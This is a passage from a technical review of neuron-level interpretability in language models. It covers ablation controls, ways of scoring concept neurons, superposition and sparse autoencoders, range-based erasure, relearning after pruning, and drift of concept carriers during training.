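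| Units changed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual problems | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| The 90 selected units | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same number of random units | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |
| Same number with the largest weights | 67.6% | 29.5% | 64.5% | 44.3% |
| 14,272 random units | 49.7% | 13.0% | 39.8% | 29.9% |
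| 144,064 random units | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing the activations of the 90 units with their average values also reduced all four scores to zero, so the collapse doesn't depend on using zero as the replacement. Searches with five different sets of prompts agreed on 97% of the units in this model, and on at least 73% in every model Ji and colleagues tested. Finding the same neurons with new prompts is therefore poor evidence that they represent a particular concept.

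Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found even smaller sets. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, removing 3 to 45 units was enough to cause a collapse. Removing three units from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000. In three models with about 70 billion parameters, removing up to 1,000 random units raised perplexity only gradually.

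Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost its ability to predict text only when all four critical units were removed together, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed the effect. Perplexity was 17.9 with all units intact, at most 18.5 with any one of the four removed, and at most 24.9 with any three removed. With all four removed, it was about 1.6 million.

Most of the critical units are outputs of a feed-forward layer's last matrix, not neurons in the sense used for GPT-2 large. They appear to be coordinates that the layer adds to the residual stream. Removing neurons in the GPT-2 large sense, by zeroing the signals that set their activations, did much less damage. Removing the ten most important ones raised perplexity from 18 to 74 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but only from 13.5 to 16.5 in the 3-billion-parameter version.

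These studies make it a serious possibility that NEAT's ten hate neurons are of this kind, but they don't show it, because none of them examined GPT-2 large. Running the edited model on a few paragraphs of ordinary text would largely settle the question.

### Controls for an ablation experiment

An experiment that removes neurons supports a claim about a concept only if it rules out simpler explanations for the damage. The cases above suggest the following controls:

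1. **The score before ablation.** Without it, readers cannot tell how much the neurons changed or whether the task was too easy to be informative.

2. **Matched neurons.** Random neurons should come from the same layers as the selected ones and have similar activations. But almost any important neuron will beat random ones, as the units found by Ji and colleagues show. Neurons that the same method selects for another concept, such as cooking, are a harder comparison. If removing the cooking neurons harms predictions on hateful comments just as much, the method has found generally important neurons.

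3. **Unrelated text and near misses.** The fall in log-probability on hateful words should be much larger than on ordinary words, including ordinary words in the same comments. For gender bias, the factual prompts from Veloso and Schütze are good near misses.

4. **Fluency and general ability.** Perplexity alone can miss serious damage. In Qwen3-8B, the units selected by Ji and colleagues raised perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, yet accuracy on all four kinds of task fell to zero. Unrelated tasks can reveal such losses. *DPN-LE* (2026) reports that existing methods for editing "personality neurons" lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5% to 66%, depending on the method and trait.

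5. **Held-out examples.** The test texts should play no part in choosing the neurons or how many to remove, and ideally some should come from another source. In the Indian experiment, Kavuri and colleagues tried 13 combinations of neurons and highlighted one that came close to 50%. With so many attempts, some will come close by luck.

6. **Another replacement value and smaller sets.** Replacing activations with averages guards against effects that come only from setting them to zero. Removing the neurons singly and in subsets shows whether one or two of them cause all the damage.

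*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) follows some of this advice. It divides its sentences into training, validation and test sets. It also includes human judgments of whether the edited model's rewritten sentences keep their original meaning, which a count of pronouns would not show.

Comparing the selected neurons with random ones is cheap. With R random sets, of which b do at least as much damage as the selected set, the chance of doing this well by luck is about

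p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

If switching off each of 99 random sets of neurons does less damage than switching off the selected set, p is 0.01. With ten neurons per set and ten comments, testing the random sets takes 990 runs of the model, about half as many as building the concept vector from 2,000 comments.

Switching off selected neurons can have a much smaller effect when generally important ones are filtered out first. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* starts with 150 candidates, including attention neurons, and excludes those that matter mainly at the start token. It then tests each remaining neuron on gender prompts and arithmetic before choosing 50. Removing these 50 from Llama-7B left arithmetic and reading comprehension intact, but raised the StereoSet score only from 58.5 to 61.6. Removing the unfiltered selection raised it to 70.4 but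 ruined the model, and much of that larger improvement probably came from the damage.

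## Selecting neurons by their activations on labelled examples

NEAT ranks neurons by their effect on target words when the model receives an artificial vector, so a neuron's response to the actual comments affects its rank only indirectly. The main alternative ranks neurons by how well their activations separate texts with the concept from texts without it. A researcher runs both groups of texts through the model once and records every neuron's activation. This method needs no concept vector, target words or readouts, but it requires texts without the concept, and a high rank is not evidence that the neuron affects the output.

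### Average precision and mean difference

In 2020, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff proposed treating each neuron as a classifier and scoring it by average precision. One sorts the texts from the neuron's highest activation to its lowest. At each text that contains the concept, one notes what share of the texts up to that point contain it, and then averages these shares:

AP = (1/P) Σ (concept texts among the top r) / r

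Here P is the number of concept texts, and r runs over their positions in the sorted list.

The mean difference is simpler. It is the neuron's average activation on concept texts minus its average on the others:

D = m̄⁺ − m̄⁻

This ranking from Antverg and Belinkov did best when they changed the neurons. Fan and colleagues call it "Probeless" because it needs no trained classifier.

The two scores can rank neurons differently. The table shows the activations of three invented neurons on three insults and three other texts. The last column is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the neuron's activations on the other texts.

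| Neuron | On insults | On other texts | Average precision | Mean difference | Difference ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| F | 6.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.0, 1.5, 0.4 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| G | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 1.7, 1.6, 1.5 | 0.38 | −1.5 | −18.4 |

For neuron F, the sorted list is insult, other, other, insult, insult, other. The shares of insults in the list down to each insult are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/5, which average 0.70. Average precision ranks E first because it depends only on the order of the activations, while the mean difference ranks F first because of one very high activation. Neuron G comes last on both scores because its activation is lower on every insult than on any other example. It also separates the two groups perfectly, and ranking by the absolute value of the mean difference would put it first.

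With three insults among six texts, a random order has an expected average precision of 0.65, so a score of 0.70 is only slightly better than chance. In larger datasets the chance level approaches the share of texts that contain the concept, so the same score can be well above chance in one dataset and close to it in another.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, used average precision to find neurons for everyday concepts such as "cat" in GPT-2 and three Pythia models. They compared 400 generated sentences about the concept with 1,000 about other concepts and kept the neurons that scored above a cut-off, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9. They interpreted a score below 0.5 as a negative association with the concept. But a random ranking of these sentences would score about 0.29, so a neuron that scores 0.4 is still positively associated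 with the concept.

The selection was fairly stable in a pilot with GPT-2, where the sets of neurons selected from eight random samples of sentences had an overlap of about 0.8 (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set). In the largest Pythia model, the overlap between the neurons for two different concepts had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of how similar the concepts are. The correlation was 0.84 between people and at most 0.25 for word embeddings. These are good signs, but some of the overlap between concepts may come from shared vocabulary. A sentence about cats often mentions other animals, and the comparison sentences did not include the concept's own word in an unrelated role.

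### Scores for more than two classes

When the examples fall into several classes, such as languages, one can compare how often a neuron is active in each. Tang and colleagues introduced an entropy score in 2024 to find neurons for particular languages. If P_j is the share of tokens in language j on which the neuron's activation is above zero, the score is

H = − Σ q_j log q_j, with q_j = P_j / Σ P_i

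A neuron active in only one language has an entropy of 0, and one equally active in four has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. Lower entropy means higher selectivity. Entropy depends only on the ratios between a neuron's activation rates in different languages, so a neuron active on 0.4% of French tokens and 0.05% of the rest gets the same score as one active on 40% and 5%. Researchers usually discard rarely active neurons first.

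Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, added a margin score, the neuron's highest frequency for any class minus its second highest. The score counts only towards the class with the highest frequency. They compared it with the entropy score, with frequency alone, and with mean deviation, which is how far a neuron's frequency for one class is from its average across all classes.

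These scores can each favour a different neuron. The next three invented neurons have the following frequencies on speech that expresses four emotions:

| Neuron | Anger | Sadness | Joy | Neutral | Entropy | Mean deviation for anger | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 70% | 68% | 69% | 69% | 1.39 | 1 point | 1 point |
| J | 60% | 55% | 5% | 5% | 0.97 | 29 points | 5 points |
| K | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.15 | 23 points | 30 points |

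Ranking neurons for anger by frequency alone puts H first, although H is active on everything. Ranking by entropy or mean deviation puts J first, although J responds to sadness nearly as often as to anger, and only ranking by the margin puts K first.

### Which score finds neurons that matter

In 2023, Fan and colleagues compared six ways of choosing neurons in BERT and two related models. They had no list of correct neurons, so they measured how well each method agreed with the others. The mean difference method agreed best with the others, with an average score of 0.53 for parts of speech in BERT, against 0.02 for a random choice. Its top neurons overlapped by up to 66% with those of a regularised classifier, although the two methods work quite differently.

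Agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right, since they can share a flaw. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and that a method that finds a different set of neurons would score poorly. They didn't switch the neurons off, and their six methods did not include average precision.

Later comparisons did use ablation. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, asked three models to name the emotion in recorded speech. For each emotion, they chose 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons using examples the model had answered correctly. They then switched these neurons off and tested the model on new recordings. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, first on the emotion used to choose the neurons and then on the other emotions.

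| Score | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Frequency | −7.6 / −7.3 | 0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy | 1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Mean deviation | −13.1 / 0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Margin | −13.5 / 1.8 | −11.7 / 0.4 | −14.6 / 0.7 |

Frequency picked neurons that hardly mattered in Kimi-Audio but that Audio Flamingo 3 depended on heavily. Audio Flamingo 3's normal accuracy was about 54%, so a loss of 35 points left little of its ability. Judged only by the first number in each cell, this selection would look like the most successful in the table. Mean deviation and the margin both led to large damage that was mostly confined to one emotion.

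The selected neurons may detect anger in the voice or promote the answer "anger". The experiment doesn't separate these roles, because losing either kind of neuron would reduce correct answers for angry speech. Neurons that promote a particular answer number can't explain the effect, since Zhao and colleagues shuffled the numbering for every question.

Strengthening the neurons had a smaller effect than removing them. Multiplying the activations of the neurons chosen by mean deviation or margin raised accuracy on the corresponding emotion by 2 to 3 points. Strengthening the neurons for all emotions at once, which requires no guess about the right answer, had mixed results and sometimes reduced accuracy. The neurons partly carried over to other collections of recordings, though those for neutral speech did so least reliably.

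The earlier study by Zhao and colleagues on culture gave less uniform results. It used questions about images from 25 cultural groups and switched off 1% of the neurons in each of three models. In Qwen2.5-VL, switching off neurons chosen by margin lowered performance by 5.5 points on their own culture and 0.6 on others, and the result for Pangea was similar. In LLaVA, neurons chosen by entropy gave the largest loss, 4.4 points, but the loss on other cultures was just as large. No score isolated culture well in LLaVA, and the best, mean deviation, gave a difference of only 0.9 points between the loss on the neurons' own culture and the loss on others.

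The change in accuracy can also understate the damage from switching off neurons. Switching off the neurons chosen by frequency in Qwen2.5-VL changed 17% of the answers but raised accuracy by only about one point, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), which uses neurons to choose training texts, also compares frequently and selectively active neurons. In one experiment, the researchers switched off 28 neurons (25 according to the results table) in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They selected the neurons either by high average activity or by the largest difference in activity between 10,000 random inputs and 10,000 examples from HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short texts. "Activity" here means the absolute size of one of the two signals that make up a gated neuron's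 activation.

| Neurons switched off | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 36.3% | 60.6% |
| Random | 66.9% | 36.2% | 60.5% |
| Highest average | 67.0% | 36.2% | 60.3% |
| Largest difference | 52.9% | 2.0% | 42.8% |

Intervening on the neurons chosen by contrast lowered accuracy by 17.8 points on average, compared with 0.3 for those chosen by average activity, which strongly supports using a comparison group. But the 28 neurons chosen by contrast are not specific to HellaSwag, because accuracy fell on all six benchmarks and fell less on HellaSwag than on average. Contrasting one benchmark with random text probably selects for whatever distinguishes benchmark questions in general. Using the other five benchmarks as the comparison group would have tested specificity better.

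Neurons can also separate two classes without being necessary for a classifier to tell them apart. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used a sparse classifier to select 53 to 92 neurons that distinguish human-written from AI-written text. The researchers replaced these neurons' activations with average values and tested a second classifier that reads all 9,216 neurons. Its accuracy fell by at most 0.11 points, about the same as when they replaced random neurons, because thousands of other neurons carried the same information. The test did not measure BERT's own output.

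### The calibrated concept profile

A neuron that separates `for` loops from other Python code may only be responding to the word "for". *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) tested for this by also showing a small code model the keyword inside strings, comments and names. The study counted each unit (here a coordinate of the feed-forward layer's output) as on or off. In layer 5, with the strictest threshold, 10 of the 16 active units for six simple statements such as `import` and `break` responded to the statement but not to the bare word. For 34 built-in names such as `print`, none of the 36 active units responded to the built-in but not to the bare word.

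Counting units as on or off made sense because most outputs in that model are exactly zero. Most language models have no such natural threshold. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, therefore developed a graded score and applied it to OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 feed-forward neurons. It uses three sets of generated prompts:

- **Set A** contains the construct in its role, such as a `for` loop.
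- **Set B** contains the same word in another role, such as "for" in a comment, a string or part of a name.
- **Set C** contains ordinary code, generated without regard to the construct.

Each of the first two sets has 720 prompts, built from eight basic forms of the construct, each in 90 settings. The variable names, surrounding statements and other details appear at rates that Wilam measured in 253,398 Python files. This avoids a problem with handwritten templates, where a neuron can look selective for a loop when it is actually responding to a variable name that appears in every example.

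Wilam reads each neuron's activation at the construct's first token, which is "for" in a loop. Set C supplies the neuron's usual mean μ and standard deviation σ at that kind of position. There are 20 kinds, one for each combination of four token classes and five parts of the prompt. With m for the activation, the score is

z = (m − μ) / σ

profile = (average z over A) − (average z over B)

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 1.4 on loops and 0.6 on other uses of "for", with a usual spread of 0.4. Its entry in the profile is 2, because its average on loops is higher by twice the spread. A neuron that averages 14 and 6 with a spread of 16 has an entry of only 0.5, although the difference between its averages is ten times as large.

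To measure the noise, Wilam generated sets A and B twice and compared the two resulting profiles. Across 188 constructs, the median cosine similarity between them was 0.986. Wilam also shuffled the labels of A and B, which should destroy the profile. The real profiles were typically about 11 times the 95th percentile of shuffled profile lengths.

The figure of 0.986 shows only that changing the names and surroundings makes little difference, because both draws used the same eight basic forms. Even models with random weights reached about 0.71. The profile also depends on the mix of prompts. When Wilam changed the proportions of the recorded details, the profile typically moved 2.3 times as far as it did between the two draws. A different but equally reasonable set of Python programs could therefore yield a noticeably different list of neurons.

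The selected neurons also depend on what counts as ordinary. For many constructs, using fewer than 20 kinds of position changed the top 5% of neurons more than redrawing the prompts did. This is a serious problem for any method that reports a list of neurons, and most studies don't measure it.

#### What the neurons for "for" have in common

Wilam takes the top 5% of entries, or 7,373 neurons, as the carriers of a construct. Two random sets of this size would share 5% of their neurons on average. The sets from the two draws for the `for` loop shared 87%, which is the most overlap one could expect between the `for` loop and any other construct.

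| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| `for` as a loop and `for` in a comprehension | 0.25–0.27 |
| `if` as a statement and `if` in an expression | 0.27 |
| `for` loops at the start of a line and indented | 0.49 |
| Random sets | 0.05 |

A comprehension is a compact way to build a list in Python, as in `[x for x in items]`. The overlap for the two uses of "for" is five times chance but less than a third of the ceiling. In the third comparison, the role is the same but the model receives two different tokens, because an indented "for" includes a space. Wilam concludes that these neurons follow neither the token alone nor the role alone.

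Part of the low overlap between roles comes from the method. Subtracting set B removes the response to the word, which a loop and a comprehension share. For constructs like `for`, about a fifth of set B contains the word in its other role, so a neuron that responds to both roles gets a lower score. The result shows that the role-specific responses differ, but not that the model uses mostly separate neurons to process the two kinds of `for`.

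Another problem is that Wilam reads the activations at the word "for". OpenCoder processes text from left to right, so at that point only the preceding text, such as a line break or a comment mark, can distinguish a loop from a comment. Some of the supposed loop neurons may therefore respond to the start of a statement. Consistent with this, the carriers for `for` include many neurons that also carry other constructs. Reading the activations at a later token would help show whether a neuron responds to loops or to the start of a statement.

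#### Switching the carriers off

For 16 constructs, Wilam zeroed the carriers and measured the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) at positions where Python's grammar determines the next token. In the fully pretrained model, zeroing the carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.40 more than zeroing random sets of the same size, which corresponds to multiplying the correct token's probability by about 0.67.

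The extra loss varied widely around the median. It was 4.99 for `lambda` and 5.95 for `try`, which lowers the probability for `try` by a further factor of about 380. The effect exceeded the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs, but it exceeded the effect of every one of 320 random sets for only eight.

These results show that many carriers matter for Python, but they are weaker evidence that the carriers of `try` matter for `try` in particular. The experiment removes 5% of the model's neurons, but it doesn't compare the damage with the effect of removing another construct's carriers, or measure the loss on unrelated text. The comparison between constructs would be especially useful because many carriers belong to several constructs.

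A larger effect does not necessarily mean a better selection. When Wilam used one mean and spread for all positions instead of 20, the median extra loss rose from 0.40 to 0.73. The cruder score selects more neurons whose activations are large because of a token's position in the text, and removing those neurons raises the loss more.

### Boosting and suppressing personality neurons

If a neuron's activation tracks a concept, changing that activation might change how the model uses the concept. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, tested this with the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire. Each statement belongs to one of five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality or open-mindedness. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to name the trait a statement describes, so the experiment tests how the model classifies personality,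 not what personality it displays.

For each trait, they ranked the feed-forward units by average precision, using each unit's value before the non-linear function at the last token of the prompt. They then changed the values of the top 30%. They boosted units for the target trait by setting each one to the 99th percentile of its values on statements about that trait. They suppressed units for the original trait by setting each one to the 1st percentile of its values on other statements.

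The first test used a linear classifier that predicts the trait from the residual stream. Harada and Hamada changed units in layer 16, where the classifier was most accurate, and counted how often its prediction switched to the target trait. Boosting only the target trait's units switched many predictions to the target and almost none to a third trait. Suppressing only the original trait's units mostly caused switches to a third trait, which makes sense because it removes evidence for one trait without adding any for another. Doing both worked best, with success rates above 80% for some traits.

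In the second test, the researchers changed the top 30% of units across the whole model and checked the label the model itself produced. The success rate was highest for extraversion, at only about 50%. Attempts to produce agreeableness or negative emotionality often gave extraversion instead. Changing only layer 16, which had worked well on the classifier, almost never produced the target label.

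The gap between the two tests is another case of a model encoding more information than it uses, but the classifier result is also easier to achieve. Harada and Hamada chose units that distinguish the traits, set them to values typical of one trait, and tested the result with a classifier trained on the same distinction. They also used the same 60 statements to choose the units, set their values and test the effect. With about 12 statements per trait, many units in the top 30% may have little to do with personality.

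Thirty percent is a large share. Llama-3-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so this means overriding about 138,000 of them when the model chooses its answer. Harada and Hamada report no results for randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to know whether the drift towards extraversion reflects shared neurons, as they suggest, or whether a heavily disturbed model tends to produce that label anyway.

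They also found that the top 10% of units for different traits overlapped far less than expected by chance. This is weak evidence that different units handle different traits, because the scoring method makes low overlap likely. A unit scores high for extraversion by ranking the extraversion statements above the others, so a high score for one trait tends to mean low scores for the rest. Harada and Hamada point out that finding units that respond to two traits together would need a different search.

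### Cost and information compared with NEAT

Both approaches run the model once per text, and these runs account for most of the computation. With 1,000 hateful comments and 1,000 near misses, the mean difference requires the same 2,000 runs as NEAT used for its concept vector. It then needs only a running total for each neuron and class. It needs no readouts, which saves about a tenth of the arithmetic for GPT-2 large and comments of 80 tokens. Average precision also requires storing one activation per neuron and text (about 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes each) and sorting them.

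Neither method takes much computation. Recording neuron activity on 150 billion tokens with Qwen3-1.7B-Base took 192 hours on a modern type of graphics processor, according to *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph*. At that rate, 2,000 comments would take less than a second. The full calibrated profile requires more work, with 569,270 prompts for all constructs, but mostly because it covers the whole language. For a typical construct, 56 prompts per set gave nearly the same profile as 720.

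More importantly, the scores measure different things. Activations on real comments include what attention has brought in from earlier words, which NEAT's one-token input leaves out. The labelled comments also include a comparison group, which excludes neurons that are active on all text. But a score based on activations alone ignores the output weights. It would find an insult detector such as the invented neuron B and miss neuron D, which promotes insulting words after "such a" whether or not an insult follows. NEAT could find D if the concept vector activates it.

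One could combine the two kinds of information at almost no extra cost by adapting the formula for a neuron's share of a mean difference. Let t be the average row of the output matrix for the target words minus the average row for a set of neutral words. The score

(m̄_k⁺ − m̄_k⁻) · (v_k · t)

is high if a neuron is more active on hateful comments and, when active, raises the logits of hateful words relative to neutral ones. Computing v_k · t for every neuron costs as much as comparing weights with a concept direction, and the score avoids NEAT's problems with signs and unrelated words. It ignores the final normalisation and, like NEAT, the later layers, so the top neurons would still need an ablation test.

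## Whether single neurons are the right unit for a concept

NEAT and most competing methods score neurons one at a time. This works best if a few neurons represent most of a concept and little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, and the usual explanation for this implies that a concept like hate may have no dedicated neuron.

### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as a topic or a grammatical role. If each feature needed its own neuron, a layer of GPT-2 large could represent at most 5,120 of them. According to the superposition hypothesis, models instead represent each feature as a direction, which is a pattern of activations across many neurons. A layer can represent far more features this way if some overlap between directions is acceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the hope that only a few features are active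 on each token, which would keep the overlap manageable.

Suppose a model has two neurons and represents three features (hate, cooking and sport) as directions 120 degrees apart. A later layer scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with the two activations. On a text about one feature, that feature scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, so the later layer can easily identify it. The table shows each feature's score on texts about it after different interventions.

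| Feature | Activations of neurons 1 and 2 | Nothing removed | Neuron 1 zeroed | Neuron 2 zeroed | Hate direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.87, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Cooking | −0.87, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sport | 0.00, −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

Neuron 1 has a positive activation only on hateful text, so its average precision as a hate neuron would be perfect. Zeroing it weakens hate and cooking equally. Hateful text and cooking text then produce identical activations (0 and 0.50), so later layers can't distinguish them. Zeroing neuron 2 erases sport and weakens the other two features. Removing the hate direction works better than zeroing either neuron, because it eliminates hate and leaves cooking and sport distinguishable.

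Even when nothing is removed, the model detects none of the three features if they all occur in one text, because their activations cancel out. The overlap between features matters less in a larger layer. With 5,120 neurons, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.014, so removing one barely affects another. Zeroing a neuron still affects every feature that uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders

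If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing the concepts in advance. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on many internal vectors h from the model. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), with simplified subscripts, it computes

h ≈ D z, with z = σ(W h + b)

Each column of D is a direction, and D has many more columns than h has coordinates. Each number in z gives the strength of one direction. Training pushes the network to rebuild h accurately while keeping almost all of z at zero. In the two-neuron model, a perfect autoencoder would have three columns and describe a hateful text with one number, the strength of the hate direction.

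An autoencoder does not necessarily find the features the model uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating the features it finds as the only correct set. Researchers can instead test whether these features are useful, for example by checking whether switching some off removes one concept and leaves others intact.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, developed two such tests. The first uses the same collection of biographies as NEAT's gender experiment. They train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on examples in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learns to rely on gender. They then zero features related to gender and measure accuracy on a balanced set:

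score = (accuracy after zeroing − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

If accuracy was 62% before and 86% after, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 92%, the score is 0.8. The second test trains a classifier for each of several classes, zeroes the features for one class, and compares how much accuracy that class's classifier loses with how much the others lose.

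On Gemma-2-2B, at least one autoencoder did well on each test with up to 50 features zeroed. Two newer designs, TopK and JumpReLU, beat the standard one. But the main comparisons are between autoencoders, so they don't show that features are better than neurons. Both tests also measure classifiers that read the model's internal vectors, and these classifiers may fail to detect a concept that the model can still express in text.

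### Ranges of activation within one neuron

Another response to polysemantic neurons is to keep the neuron as the unit but assign each concept only part of the neuron's range of values. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied coordinates of the hidden state near the end of several models, which they call neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, one coordinate had middling values on news about microprocessors, higher values on technology stories about business, such as a pricing plan for Wi-Fi, and lower values on stories that touched on sport or world affairs.

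Their method, NeuronLens, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a coordinate's values on texts with the target concept. It sets the coordinate to zero only when its value falls in the range

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

This range covers about 99% of the target's values if they follow a normal distribution, as they roughly do in these models. The method affects other concepts less when their values are further from the target's. Suppose the target has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives a range of 1 to 3. If another concept has a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation, fewer than 1% of its values fall in that range. If its mean is 2.4 instead, about 93% do, and the method differs little from zeroing the whole coordinate.

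Haider and colleagues tried to erase one class at a time from text classification by changing the coordinates with the highest activations for that class. On news topics, they changed half of the coordinates in BERT and GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for the erased class and then for the others.

| Model and task | Whole coordinate zeroed | Only the range zeroed |
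|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | −27.1 / 1.2 | −26.1 / 1.3 |
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 / −15.5 | −84.9 / −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | −81.0 / −15.4 | −78.2 / −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | −93.4 / −66.0 | −93.5 / −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia categories | −99.2 / −91.2 | −98.6 / −66.3 |

Using ranges instead of whole coordinates considerably reduced the side effects in GPT-2. In Llama, the side effects remained so large that neither method isolated the concept. Even in GPT-2, ranges did not do better for every class within a task. Erasing science and technology news lowered accuracy on other topics by 8.0 points with ranges and by only 2.4 with whole coordinates.

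Part of the benefit may come from changing fewer values. Zeroing the same number of values at random would show how much the ranges contribute. Haider and colleagues also chose coordinates by activation alone, and this selection may cause some of the side effects they set out to reduce.

### Concepts that return after retraining

A model that represents a concept with many neurons might also rebuild it after losing some of them. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this in DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They trained each model to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked neurons for location names by difference in average activation, zeroed the weights of the top half, and trained the model on the same task again. The neurons in this study also appear to be coordinates of the layers' outputs. The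 table shows the F1 score for all names.

| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons | DistilGPT2, location neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Two rounds of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Eight rounds | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and recovered most of it after two passes through the training data. The last layer's share of the neurons most strongly tied to locations fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. Relearning also made a neuron in layer 5 more polysemantic. It had responded to words like "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and it came to respond most to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" while still responding to "Bronze" and "Egyptian".

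Lo and colleagues retrained the pruned model on data that labelled every location, which in effect taught it the concept again. The experiment therefore shows that the remaining half of the model can learn the task quickly, but not that a concept would return if the model were retrained on something unrelated. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the supposed location neurons, so the ranking evidently didn't find the neurons that mattered most for the task.

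*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that an image generator could still draw dogs, without any retraining, after the researchers switched off all 14 neurons they had identified for "dog". This suggests that other neurons also carried the concept. Switching off 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also changed pictures of unrelated subjects, such as a realistic man, which suggests that the selected neurons were polysemantic.

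Networks do not always recover from losing neurons. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), two image classifiers fell to chance accuracy after losing the 10% of neurons with the largest weights, and stayed there through 20 rounds of retraining. They recovered from the loss of any other group. The permanent damage came mainly from losing a narrow band of neurons around the top 0.1%. These neurons are more like the small sets that can disable a whole language model than like concept neurons, so the neurons that a network cannot replace may be the ones with the least specific role.

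### Carriers that change during training

The neurons that carry a concept can change during training, even when none are removed. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) applied the calibrated profile to 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, saved between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens into training. A construct's carriers are again the top 5% of neurons in its profile.

Performance on the 16 constructs in the earlier ablation experiment stopped improving by 84 billion tokens, about 4% of the way through training, but the model's dependence on the carriers kept growing. The extra loss from removing the current carriers instead of random neurons rose from 0.06 at the first checkpoint to 0.25 at 84 billion tokens, and then to the 0.40 already reported for the fully pretrained model.

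The carriers never settled for any of the 169 constructs in the study. Redrawing the prompts at a single checkpoint replaces about 16% of a carrier set, so Wilam subtracted this from the measured change. Over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps, or roughly 100 billion tokens, the remaining change was 40% of the set early in this period and still 30% near the end. To check whether the method could have missed a settling point, Wilam inserted artificial ones into the data. The method detected 99% of abrupt ones placed at up to 1.5 trillion tokens, but it would have missed gradual settling after about 500 billion.

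Old carriers also lost much of their importance. Only 14% of the neurons that carried a construct at 84 billion tokens still carried it at the end of training. Removing the old set harmed the final model by 0.14 more than removing random neurons did, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so the old set may have mattered no more than random neurons.

The turnover isn't completely random. Of the neurons that left a carrier set, 57% later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside the set at the time. Wilam's best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training keeps moving the model among them.

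Drift is a problem for neuron lists, but also for the whole profile, which kept changing, though ever more slowly. Not all small circuits drift this way. Wilam notes that the neurons Yao and colleagues identified for subject-verb agreement largely persisted once their number had fallen to a few dozen. Each carrier set contains 7,373 neurons, so many of them may be interchangeable, unlike those in a smaller circuit.

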